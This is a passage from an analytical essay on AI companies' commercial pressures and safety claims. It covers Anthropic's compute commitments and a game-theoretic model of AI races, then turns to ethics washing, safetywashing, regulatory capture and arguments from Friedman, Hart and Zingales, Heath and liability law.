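Anthropic has to arrange its computing power years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) writes that the company's bills are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. The Los Angeles Times reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

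Press totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend range from about $450 billion to $900 billion, mostly because they count different things. The lowest comes from the Wall Street Journal, which read a draft prospectus and counted agreements to rent cloud computing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also counted capacity that Anthropic expects to receive from 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) summed all the deals named in the October filing. In November, Anthropic published its own total.

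| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz | Cloud rental agreements over seven to ten years |
| Roughly $500 billion | Los Angeles Times | Deals for chips and data centres, including the maximum payable to SpaceXAI |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion in signed deals, plus $125–150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
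| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | All the deals named in the October filing, including $161 billion in rent on Broadcom equipment and the capacity due from 2028 |
| $900.9 billion | Observer | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, running to 2045 |

When first published, Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion, the largest figure, excluded another $150–175 billion in possible payments under deals without a fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). But Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the total is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. The Los Angeles Times counts the SpaceXAI deal among the payments Anthropic can't avoid, but Tom's Hardware found that either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

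How soon the money falls due matters more than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and expects to have incurred $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The latter figure is unrelated to the Journal's $450 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the first year's bill. After that, the bills average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, and revenue would have to rise by some 70% to match them. Anthropic is in no immediate danger, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September, and the listing brought in about $79 billion more. But in the long run, it can pay these bills only if it grows very quickly.

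Little of this computing is used to answer customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion. Most of the computing power went into training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If Anthropic only sold the Claude models it already had, it would make plenty of money until a rival offered something better. The pressure comes mainly from the need to have the next model, as one would expect on the structural view.

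In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing costs through 2030. The periods differ, but at least part of the larger figure was probably a goal rather than a binding commitment. Google, Meta and Amazon can pay for data centres with money from their other businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have to raise it from outside, as Muppidi and Huang point out, so the two companies founded on a promise to put humanity first are also among the most exposed to pressure from investors.

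Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can pay even if demand disappoints. If it still does so, one slow year shouldn't force it into decisions it would otherwise avoid. But its minimum purchase commitments were about $55 billion at the time and had reached $265.6 billion by mid-2026, so his statement gives investors less assurance about the larger sum.

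### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the structural view into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

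A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is large, the most skilful team usually wins however careful it is, and when μ is small, a weak team can win by being reckless.

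Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*. A team that adds a little safety gains in the 1/*n* of cases in which it wins. But each unit of added safety also lowers its chance of winning by 1/μ, and losing to an equally safe rival costs it *e* × *s*. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss:

1/*n* = *es*/μ, so *s* = μ/(*en*),

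or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

When μ and enmity (*e*) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity is halved with two teams, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Information about capability increases the risk. If each team learns its own capability before choosing its safety level, the risk in the two-team example rises from 50% to 67%. Weak teams cut safety to keep a chance of winning, and stronger teams expect this, so they also face pressure to cut it. If every team can see the others' capabilities, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to that margin divided by *e*, so a team far ahead can be perfectly safe, while a team barely ahead can maintain almost no safety. AI developers publish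 test scores with nearly every release, and the leading models are often close together, so the developers may be in something like this last position.

More teams usually mean more risk, but in the equations a third team slightly lowers the danger if the teams know only their own capability and *e* is below one seventh. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can be more careful without losing its lead.

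Every team in this model rates a disaster as the worst possible outcome, and none is greedy, but each still risks causing a disaster because it wants to win. Enmity (*e*) need not involve hatred. Founders who think that only they can be trusted with powerful AI have a high *e*, and the model implies that this conviction makes a race more dangerous when their rivals share it about themselves.

Armstrong and his colleagues model a single race with one prize, whereas real developers release one system after another, learn from mistakes and divide the market. The researchers' model also treats safety purely as a handicap. The Amodeis' commercial argument is that customers reward safety, and a simpler game can show how large that reward would have to be.

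### Two firms and a premium for care

Suppose that two developers each choose to be careful or fast. The numbers are invented, and stand for what the firm in question earns.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 5 | 2 |
| Firm is fast | 8 | 3 |

Suppose two AI firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which each chooses to be fast or careful. If its rival is careful, a firm earns 8 by being fast and 5 by being careful. If its rival is fast, it earns 3 by being fast and 2 by being careful. Being fast earns more in both cases, whatever the firms' intentions, so both choose it and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each had both been careful.

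Now let customers pay a premium *q* to any firm that is careful. A careful firm earns 5 + *q* against a careful rival and 2 + *q* against a fast one. There are three possibilities:

- If *q* is below 1, both firms are still fast.
- If *q* is between 1 and 3, one firm is careful and the other fast. Care pays against a fast rival, because 2 + *q* is more than 3, but speed pays against a careful rival, because 5 + *q* is less than 8.
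- If *q* is above 3, care pays whatever the rival does, and both firms are careful.

In the middle case, which is the interesting one for Anthropic, the premium is 2. The careful firm earns 4, the fast firm earns 8, and neither gains by switching, so care becomes a market niche. The public is still exposed to whatever the fast firm does, though someone who looked only at the careful firm might take its success as proof that responsibility is profitable. A race to the top requires a premium above 3, but a careful firm can prosper for years on a smaller one.

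The niche may not last, either. Suppose staying at the frontier costs 3, which both firms can pay. If growing compute bills raise the cost to 5, only the fast firm can still pay, even though customers value what the careful firm offers. The careful firm then has to find more money, become faster or settle for weaker models.

The size of *q* also depends on whom the care protects. It may be well above 3 for the reliability that customers plainly pay for, and close to zero for care that protects only strangers. If so, the market would lead both firms to make their models reliable but to choose speed over care in everything else.

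### Changing the payoffs

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, looked for ways out of this trap in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Askell later moved to Anthropic. They name five conditions that make it more rational for developers to cooperate on safety, and four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Developers can raise what they earn when all are careful (5) or what a careful firm keeps when its rival cheats (2). They can also lower what a cheat gains (8) or what everyone gets when nobody is careful (3). The fifth condition is trust that the others will cooperate.

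In the original game, trust gives a firm no reason to be careful, because a firm that is certain its rival will be careful still does best by going fast and collecting 8. Trust matters only if the payoffs change. Suppose that a single fast firm is enough to cause an accident that lowers each firm's payoff by 4, perhaps because the public turns against the whole industry. Two careful firms still get 5 each, but a firm that goes fast against a careful rival now gets 4, and the rival gets −2. Two fast firms get −1 each. Each firm's best reply is now to match its rival, and with these numbers a firm should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful.

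Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that states racing to build superintelligence face what game theorists call a trust dilemma. If the technology is as dangerous as the case for racing assumes, they say, each state should prefer that nobody race, provided it is confident the others are holding back. Their argument concerns governments, but Anthropic's position looks similar. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, while the company has told investors that it won't do so alone. A cynic would call this an excuse, but a sincere player in a trust dilemma would also refuse to slow down alone, so the policy itself can't show whether Amodei is sincere.

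AI companies would show their sincerity by trying to make trust possible. Askell and her colleagues recommend joint research, more outside oversight, rewards for meeting safety standards, and correcting mistaken beliefs about how AI development works. A company that wrongly believes its rival is racing can start a race. Embedded evaluators could help if they can tell each company what the others are doing.

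Defenders of the structural view have two good replies. The first is that trust gets harder as the number of firms grows. If any one of five rivals can cause the accident, and each is 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all five are careful is only about 59%. At 85% each, it falls to 44%, and with the numbers above a firm would do better to go fast. The second is that a company can lose no more than it is worth. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company, so the loss of 4 that a firm counts may be a small part of the real loss. For this reason, the Financial Times columnist wants the law to make investors liable.

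The structural view is weaker on how quickly the market removes unprofitable firms. In Alchian's account they disappear, but frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen serious developers, and several could lose money for years without closing. Founder control weakens market pressure further. Public shareholders who think Anthropic is too cautious can do nothing about it, as the Los Angeles Times complains. The founders' freedom to ignore shareholders would be worrying in an ordinary company, but it is useful here because it protects that caution. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta, though, and that doesn't guarantee caution. Founder control gives the founders' motives more influence over what the company does, including when they want to go faster.

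The claim that profit wins "every time" is also hard to test. Amodei held Claude back in 2022, which looks like a counterexample. A structuralist can answer that he was protecting the firm's reputation and therefore its long-run profits. But if every act of restraint is treated as long-term profit-seeking, no act of restraint could count against the claim. The claim is stronger as a prediction that companies will abandon restraint where it reduces profit the most and has to last the longest. On that reading, events like Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy are more relevant than any single delay.

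Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how long its founders could afford to delay a release. If a delay cost the company a tenth of its revenue for one quarter, it would lose about $1.7 billion, or little more than 1% of the money it had available before the listing. It can afford that, so it can't fairly blame the market if it refuses to wait a few weeks for a safety test. A two-year delay would be much harder to afford, because by the end of it the company would owe well over $100 billion a year and would have to pay with the revenue from an old model.

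## The case that the label protects the companies

A structural critic can grant that Dario Amodei is honest and still expect Anthropic to cut corners. Other, more suspicious critics say that talk of responsibility helps the companies whether or not it improves anyone's behavior, though they disagree about how.

The mildest version of this case is that talk of responsibility attracts customers, staff and investors. Few dispute this, since Anthropic's founders say the same in making their own case. Critics who speak of "doom marketing" add that warnings of catastrophe advertise how powerful the product is. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the Trump White House on AI, says that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that hurt smaller rivals. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, suggests that AI companies want rules that leave their business intact, and compares their proposals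 to oil companies' climate pledges. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thinks Amodei's warnings amount to a claim that only Anthropic should build AI.

### Ethics washing and safetywashing

Ethics washing means using the language or institutions of ethics to gain trust or avoid regulation, without a matching change in conduct. It resembles greenwashing, in which an oil company might spend little on a butterfly reserve and millions on advertising it. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner argues that governments unable or unwilling to regulate technology treat ethics as an easier alternative. He describes a panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government when it came to the health data of 1.6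 million people, which DeepMind had received without a legal basis.

Wagner doesn't reject company ethics altogether. He sets six minimum conditions for taking it seriously:

1. Outsiders with a stake take part early and regularly.
2. Somebody independent oversees the work.
3. The company explains how it reached its decisions.
4. It has a stable list of standards and can justify its choice of them.
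5. Ethics does not replace fundamental rights.
6. The company says how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens when they conflict.

In March 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise on its AI principles. The members were unpaid and would meet four times a year, and Google's engineers could ignore their recommendations. Google dissolved the council nine days later, after protests about who was on it. The council would have partly met Wagner's first condition, but probably not the second.

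Floridi (2019) distinguishes two practices that are both called "ethics washing". Ethics bluewashing makes a company look more ethical than it is, while ethics lobbying uses ethics to delay or avoid legislation. A company can do either without the other. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns of the opposite mistake, where critics dismiss moral philosophy itself as a façade because companies have misused it. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that criticism of AI can hide our own responsibility for the values these systems embody. Both are right that cynics who dismiss every ethical statement avoid the work of checking any of them.

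"Safetywashing" applies the idea to research on AI safety. Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, used the word in an online essay, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave it a narrower, measurable meaning. They use it for progress in a model's capabilities that is presented as progress in safety. They ran 26 chat models through standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score per model. Then they checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on tests that developers treat as measures of safety.

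Scores on alignment tests often correlated with general capability. The rank correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers for how well they match human preferences, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models. Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 67% on average, so these two alignment tests measured something close to general ability. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work.

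This result shows how safetywashing could happen, not that any company has done it, and the models tested are now old. But it matters for the commercial argument for safety, because following instructions well is part of what customers mean by a safe model, and it seems to improve as models become more capable. A developer can market that improvement as responsibility even if it would have made it anyway.

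### What the critic has to show

All these charges concern the label's effects, so a company can't answer them by proving that its founders are sincere. A sincere promise can reassure a senator as well as a false one, and perhaps better. Critics also can't prove their case just by showing that a company profits from the label, since a careful surgeon gets more patients because of her reputation and isn't accused of washing.

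To show that the label protects a company, a critic has to show that the company's statements raised trust or reduced scrutiny, and that its conduct did not match them. A company whose conduct does match deserves the trust, and if its statements changed neither trust nor scrutiny, they may have been hypocritical but did not protect it. Timing complicates this, because a company can keep a promise for years, win trust by it, and then drop the promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

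A company that claims little about its ethics can't be guilty of ethics washing. Meta has said much less than Anthropic about protecting humanity from its models, so it is less exposed to the charge, but this isn't evidence that Meta behaves better.

### Doom marketing

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes doom marketing as hyping products "as so good that they're bad". The description was prompted by a June 2026 blog post in which Anthropic, days after filing confidentially to go public, suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

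*AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a Straits Times column from that April, makes the case at more length. It recalls that in 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous for general release, then released it anyway, and the only result was more public curiosity about OpenAI. The columnist sees the same technique in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, which came with a slick video. The column also cites research going back to the 1940s that found speakers are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their own arguments.

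The charge fits GPT-2 better than Mythos. Mythos found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, and the columnist calls this evidence "unsettling". A company should give an accurate warning even if it also impresses buyers. Even with GPT-2, OpenAI could not have been certain beforehand that the model was harmless.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that the people issuing these warnings began before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Ten months before he founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The essay adds that researchers with no company to promote are worried too, citing a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least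 a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad.

That rules out the idea that the companies invented the danger to raise their share price. Talk of danger can still be good advertising, though, even when the belief behind it is old and honest. The customers who explained why they chose Claude talked about accuracy, security and code, and none mentioned a threat to humanity. Investors may be different, because a model that could threaten humanity could presumably also make a lot of money.

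Amodei's friendlier critics say he is *bad* at marketing. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker argued that Amodei's warnings had helped cause a public backlash, particularly against data centres, and that he should be a more positive advocate for his industry. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (The Indian Express, 2026), Amodei answers that he talks about benefits as much as risks, and blames a wider "crisis of trust". He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. Baker and the doom-marketing critics could both be right, if the warnings attract investors and frighten voters. But frightening voters would seriously harm a company that depends on local permission to build data centres.

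### Who gets to decide

Huang said at a press briefing in Paris in June 2025 that Amodei believes AI is "so scary that only they should do it". Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, also reports that Huang wants developers to build AI openly instead of asking people to trust work done "in a dark room". Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe AI, and had asked for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic too. By May 2026 Huang was accusing some chief executives of a "God complex", according to Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*.

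The denial is accurate, but Huang has a point. The argument for competing as the careful firm depends on the idea that the world is safer if Anthropic leads, and people who accept that idea will find reasons for Anthropic to have more power. A former employee told The Washington Post, in a passage reprinted by The Week, that many of the staff think it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power. The New Republic reaches a similar conclusion from the other end of politics, asking who else could know how to regulate these machines if only Amodei and Altman understand their awesome powers.

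Anthropic asks for outside inspection, which a company that wanted to keep this special knowledge to itself would not do. But inspection does not give outsiders control over what they find.

The critics have interests as well. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who builds AI, so it gains when more companies build it. Mint reports that Huang lobbied successfully for looser limits on selling chips to China, which Amodei called "an enormous geopolitical mistake". Reid Hoffman, who told critics that Anthropic was "one of the good guys", also has an interest, because he is a partner in a firm that has invested in it, according to Fortune (2025). Profiting from an opinion doesn't make it wrong, whether the opinion is Huang's, Hoffman's or Amodei's.

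### The regulatory capture charge

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules that govern it to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal case, because an industry cares more about its rules than anybody else does. Bruce Yandle added in 1983 that capture works best when the rules also have moral support. His example was the American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed them out of conviction, and bootleggers welcomed them because they closed legal sellers for a day. The Baptists' sincerity made the laws easier to pass without reducing the bootleggers' profits. Anthropic's critics think it plays both parts, supporting AI regulation out of conviction and benefiting when the rules restrict its competitors.

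In October 2025 Sacks, Trump's AI advisor, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks was answering Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature" in an essay quoted by 404 Media. Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

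Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related charge after Anthropic published an account of a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. He said that companies like Anthropic use dubious studies to get rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run (The Decoder, *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*). After the 2026 listing, Wilcox (2026) repeated the charge from the political right and argued that Anthropic's business depends on keeping its models closed and expensive (*Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*).

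California's SB 53 is a good test because it became law and Anthropic helped shape it. The law requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. In October 2025, when its own revenue was running at $7 billion a year, Anthropic said in a statement that it had supported this exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. It added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

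Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs every covered company $5 million a year. A firm with $500 million in revenue would pay 1% of it, and Anthropic in October 2025 would have paid about 0.07%. A startup with $20 million in revenue would pay nothing because it falls below the law's threshold. The law favours the largest companies over mid-sized ones, as fixed costs usually do, but it spares the startups that Sacks says he is defending. Someone trying to drive out startups would have set the threshold much lower.

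Sacks has a better argument in SB 53, which gave Anthropic a commercial advantage. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so the law cost it almost nothing and obliged its rivals to catch up. But a company that believed in a race to the top would want this too, so Anthropic's support for the law doesn't show whether it is a sincere "Baptist" or a self-interested "bootlegger." That support does count against the older charge of ethics washing, because a company that uses ethics to escape regulation would not ask the state to turn its voluntary promise into a legal duty.

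### What the companies supported and paid for

The companies differ more clearly in their wider record on regulation. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a new agency to license the most powerful models. One senator was impressed enough to ask whether Altman would be qualified to run it. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had been lobbying to soften the European Union's AI law. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill stricter than SB 53, and OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

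Anthropic first asked for amendments to the bill, including the removal of the state's power to sue over bad safety practices before any harm had occurred. After legislators accepted many of these, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. A critic can say that Anthropic weakened the bill and then supported it only faintly, but the company still came closer to backing a binding law than its three rivals did.

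OpenAI did not press for strong federal rules, as it should have if it objected only to state ones. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government shield developers from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership. That May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Google and Meta, among others, urged the Senate to pass it. Anthropic opposed the ban because it offered no federal rules in place of the state ones, and the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1. On SB 53, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

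AI companies, executives and investors have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that wants a single, light national framework for AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Meta set up its own committees and was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections, The New York Times reported in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

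OpenAI fits the critics' description best. Altman's testimony in 2023 won him trust in the Senate, and his company then resisted several rules that would have bound it. It is harder to show that his testimony caused the lack of a federal law, since Congress rarely passes laws on technology. Altman may also have changed his mind about licensing, but suspicion is reasonable when a company reverses its position after getting credit for it.

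Anthropic's $20 million donation divides the critics. Someone like Sacks would call it capture because the company is paying to elect the people who will regulate it, but it could reassure someone worried about ethics washing, since it suggests that Anthropic wants the rules it asks for. Amodei complains that Silicon Valley treats all regulation as capture. He has a point, because no company could clear itself if supporting a rule proved capture and opposing it proved evasion. Sacks replied that deep-pocketed industry groups often get governments to write rules their way. That is also true, which is a reason to examine whom each proposal would bind.

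By that standard, Amodei's proposals of June 2026 are more impressive than SB 53. He wants the government to have the power to "block or deter deployment" of models it considers too dangerous, and Anthropic would be among the first companies affected because it has some of the most capable models. The New Republic counters that such ideas have little chance while Donald Trump is president, so Amodei risks little by proposing them. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was also pushing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI's record since 2023 is a reason to wait for the text of a bill, and to see whether the company still supports it when the government could use it to block OpenAI's next model.

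## The case that responsibility must come from law

A fourth view of responsible capitalism holds that companies should pursue profit within rules, and that the public should write those rules. On this view, it matters little whether Dario Amodei or Sam Altman is sincere. The Financial Times columnist who calls AI developers "just companies" reaches the same conclusion, writing that some of the risks AI creates "can only be managed by citizens, not companies".

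Economists and philosophers were debating this division of labour long before commercial chatbots existed. They disagree about whether a firm that does more than the law requires is acting coherently, unnecessarily or wrongly.

### Whose money is it?

The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, gave the classic argument that a company acts wrongly when it gives up profit for social goals. Friedman argued that an executive works for the company's owners and should run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". If he spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's own interest requires, he is spending the shareholders' money when returns fall and the customers' money when prices rise. In effect, he is imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it, though nobody elected him to do either. He probably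 won't spend it well, since knowing how to run a company doesn't make him an expert on social problems.

For a developer with ordinary shareholders, responsible capitalism is therefore a mistake if it costs money and otherwise redundant. Friedman described social responsibility as frequently "a cloak" for spending that served the company anyway, and he could not summon much indignation about it.

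Anthropic is an awkward case for Milton Friedman. He allowed that owners might set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as a hospital, and that its manager should then serve that purpose. Anthropic told investors about its mission before they bought shares, so its managers can say they are spending the money roughly as the owners agreed. Friedman's complaint about unelected officials is harder to answer, because Amodei still decides how much risk everybody else will bear. But it applies more strongly to a careless developer, which also imposes risks on people who never voted for them.

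Friedman would leave that cost to legislation. Until a law passes, he would have the developer obey existing laws and try to persuade voters if it wants stricter rules. He would also have it compete "without deception or fraud", so even his minimal standard forbids false claims about safety.

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree that a company should serve its shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. Someone who pays extra for an electric car would presumably like the companies she part-owns to pollute less too. Friedman argued that the company should make the money and let her give it away. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, where her dollar does as much good as the company's, but not where profit and damage come from the same act and individuals can't undo the damage. Their example is Walmart's sale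 of high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. A shareholder who gives her dividends to gun control may well achieve less than Walmart would by not selling the magazines.

AI developers can cause some harms that money can make up for and others that it can't. If a model puts translators out of work, money can make up for at least part of the loss, whoever pays it. But if a model gives someone instructions for making a virus, shareholders can't use their dividends to take those instructions back. Friedman's division of labour therefore works least well for the worst risks of AI.

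In Hart and Zingales's model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one that earns more but does damage *d* to outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ, from 0 if she doesn't care to 1 if she counts it like a loss of her own. She votes for the clean action if

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit)/*d*.

If the clean action earns $100 and the dirty one earns $150 but causes $60 of pollution, a shareholder votes clean only if λ, the weight she gives to harm to others relative to profit, is above 5/6. For AI, the harm could be much larger relative to the profit. If postponing a model cost $2 billion and prevented $100 billion of expected harm, any λ above 2% would be enough, so even shareholders who cared only a little about others would vote to wait.

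On this theory, responsible capitalism is consistent as long as shareholders want it, and redundant if the law already makes the company pay for the damage it does. But it may not last. A bidder who cares only about money can offer more than a clean company is worth, buy it and make it dirty. Each small shareholder sells because her shares are very unlikely to decide whether the bid succeeds. A buyer who did the reverse, paying full price for a dirty company and cleaning it up, would lose money. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They note that American takeover rules have weakened it, and propose that shareholders vote directly on such choices.

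*The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic rise in shareholder pressure over environmental and social issues, including some that is likely to reduce a company's market value. At Anthropic, though, the founders hold most of the ordinary votes, so in practice it is their λ that counts.

Competition makes the shareholders' choice harder. If a clean company loses the whole market to a dirty rival with lower costs, the damage happens anyway. The clean company's owners must then ask whether they may do harm that somebody else would otherwise do. This is the replaceability argument again, and Hart and Zingales do not resolve it.

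### Profit at other people's expense

In a 2007 article, *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath accepts that managers may aim only at profit, but restricts how they may get it. He compares markets to sport, where runners train harder to beat one another and we encourage them because spectators benefit. Steroids also help a runner win, but they ruin competitors' health and force other runners to take them too. Heath likens cutting costs through efficiency to training, and pushing costs onto outsiders to taking steroids. His example comes from Hungary in 1994, where paprika makers improved the colour of their product by grinding in old paint, much of which contained lead. Honest producers came under pressure to do the same, and officials eventually had to order all the country's paprika off the shelves.

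Legislators can't foresee every such trick, and Heath calls the law "a blunt instrument". He therefore proposes five duties that apply even where the law is silent. For an AI developer they would mean roughly this:

- **Do not exploit market failures.** A developer may not make its money by leaving strangers to bear the risk of its models.
- **Do not cheat.** It must obey safety rules even when the fine is smaller than the gain.
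- **Do not game the rules.** If a law covers models above a certain amount of computing power, it may not train a dangerous model just below that amount to escape the law.
- **Take the high road.** A rival's recklessness may excuse it for cutting safety, but does not give it permission.
- **Do not oppose rules that correct a market failure.** Heath's example of a breach is the oil industry's fight against the ban on leaded petrol.

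The first duty relies on managers' knowledge, because they can usually tell better than outsiders whether they have reduced a cost or merely moved it. The last duty treats a company's lobbying as part of its conduct.

Heath's account makes responsible capitalism consistent, but it would also make it redundant if laws were perfect. In a passage from his later book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, he concedes that companies would have no further social responsibility towards the environment if they bore all the costs they impose. Actual laws are far from this, and Heath admits that competition would probably stop any corporation from keeping all five duties in the near term. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) objects that in real markets his approach demands too much if the aim is efficiency and too little if firms give up on that aim.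 For example, a strict reading of the first duty might forbid any frontier AI model that carries even a small chance of catastrophe, since nobody could compensate the victims, while a looser reading leaves the manager to decide how much risk is too much.

Stakeholder theory gives law the smallest role. Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”*, reject the idea that ethics and economics are separate subjects. They want managers to ask what their firm is for and what it owes the people it affects, and then to find arrangements that benefit all of them, with profit as the result. On this view, responsible capitalism is consistent and amounts to little more than good management. Google was one of the firms they admired for it. They also tell managers that looking after stakeholders helps avoid "the folly of regulation and government expropriation",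 a reason Friedman might have liked.

Stakeholder capitalism works best for people who can walk away, such as a supplier who can find another buyer or an engineer who can resign. Somebody who might die in an engineered epidemic never made a deal with the developer and can't opt out of the risk. Freeman, Martin and Parmar complain in *Stakeholder Capitalism* that the usual stories about capitalism assume a winner-take-all mentality, but AI developers do seem to think they are in a winner-take-all contest.

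Even so, the 2004 article contains a stricter principle than anything in Friedman. It says that shareholders' rights cannot justify limiting other people's freedom "without their consent". It also says that the parties to a deal should pay for its safeguards instead of passing the cost to outsiders. A developer that took the consent principle seriously would need the public's permission before exposing it to a grave risk. The public has no practical way to give permission except through government, so stakeholder theory leads back to the regulation it was meant to avoid.

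### The liability gap

The simplest way to make a company consider outsiders is to let people it harms sue. The Financial Times columnist favours this over a duty to warn, and suggests treating AI like explosives and other useful but dangerous products. If a company must pay for all the harm it does, it has a financial reason to prevent it, whatever its directors believe.

For most accidents this works tolerably well. It fails when the damage is greater than the company's assets, which the legal economist Steven Shavell called "the judgment proof problem" in a 1986 paper of that name. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected harm is

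0.1% × $100 trillion = $100 billion.

But a developer worth $1.75 trillion has only $1.75 trillion to lose. Its expected loss is at most

0.1% × $1.75 trillion = $1.75 billion,

which is less than 2% of the expected harm. The other 98% falls on everybody else.

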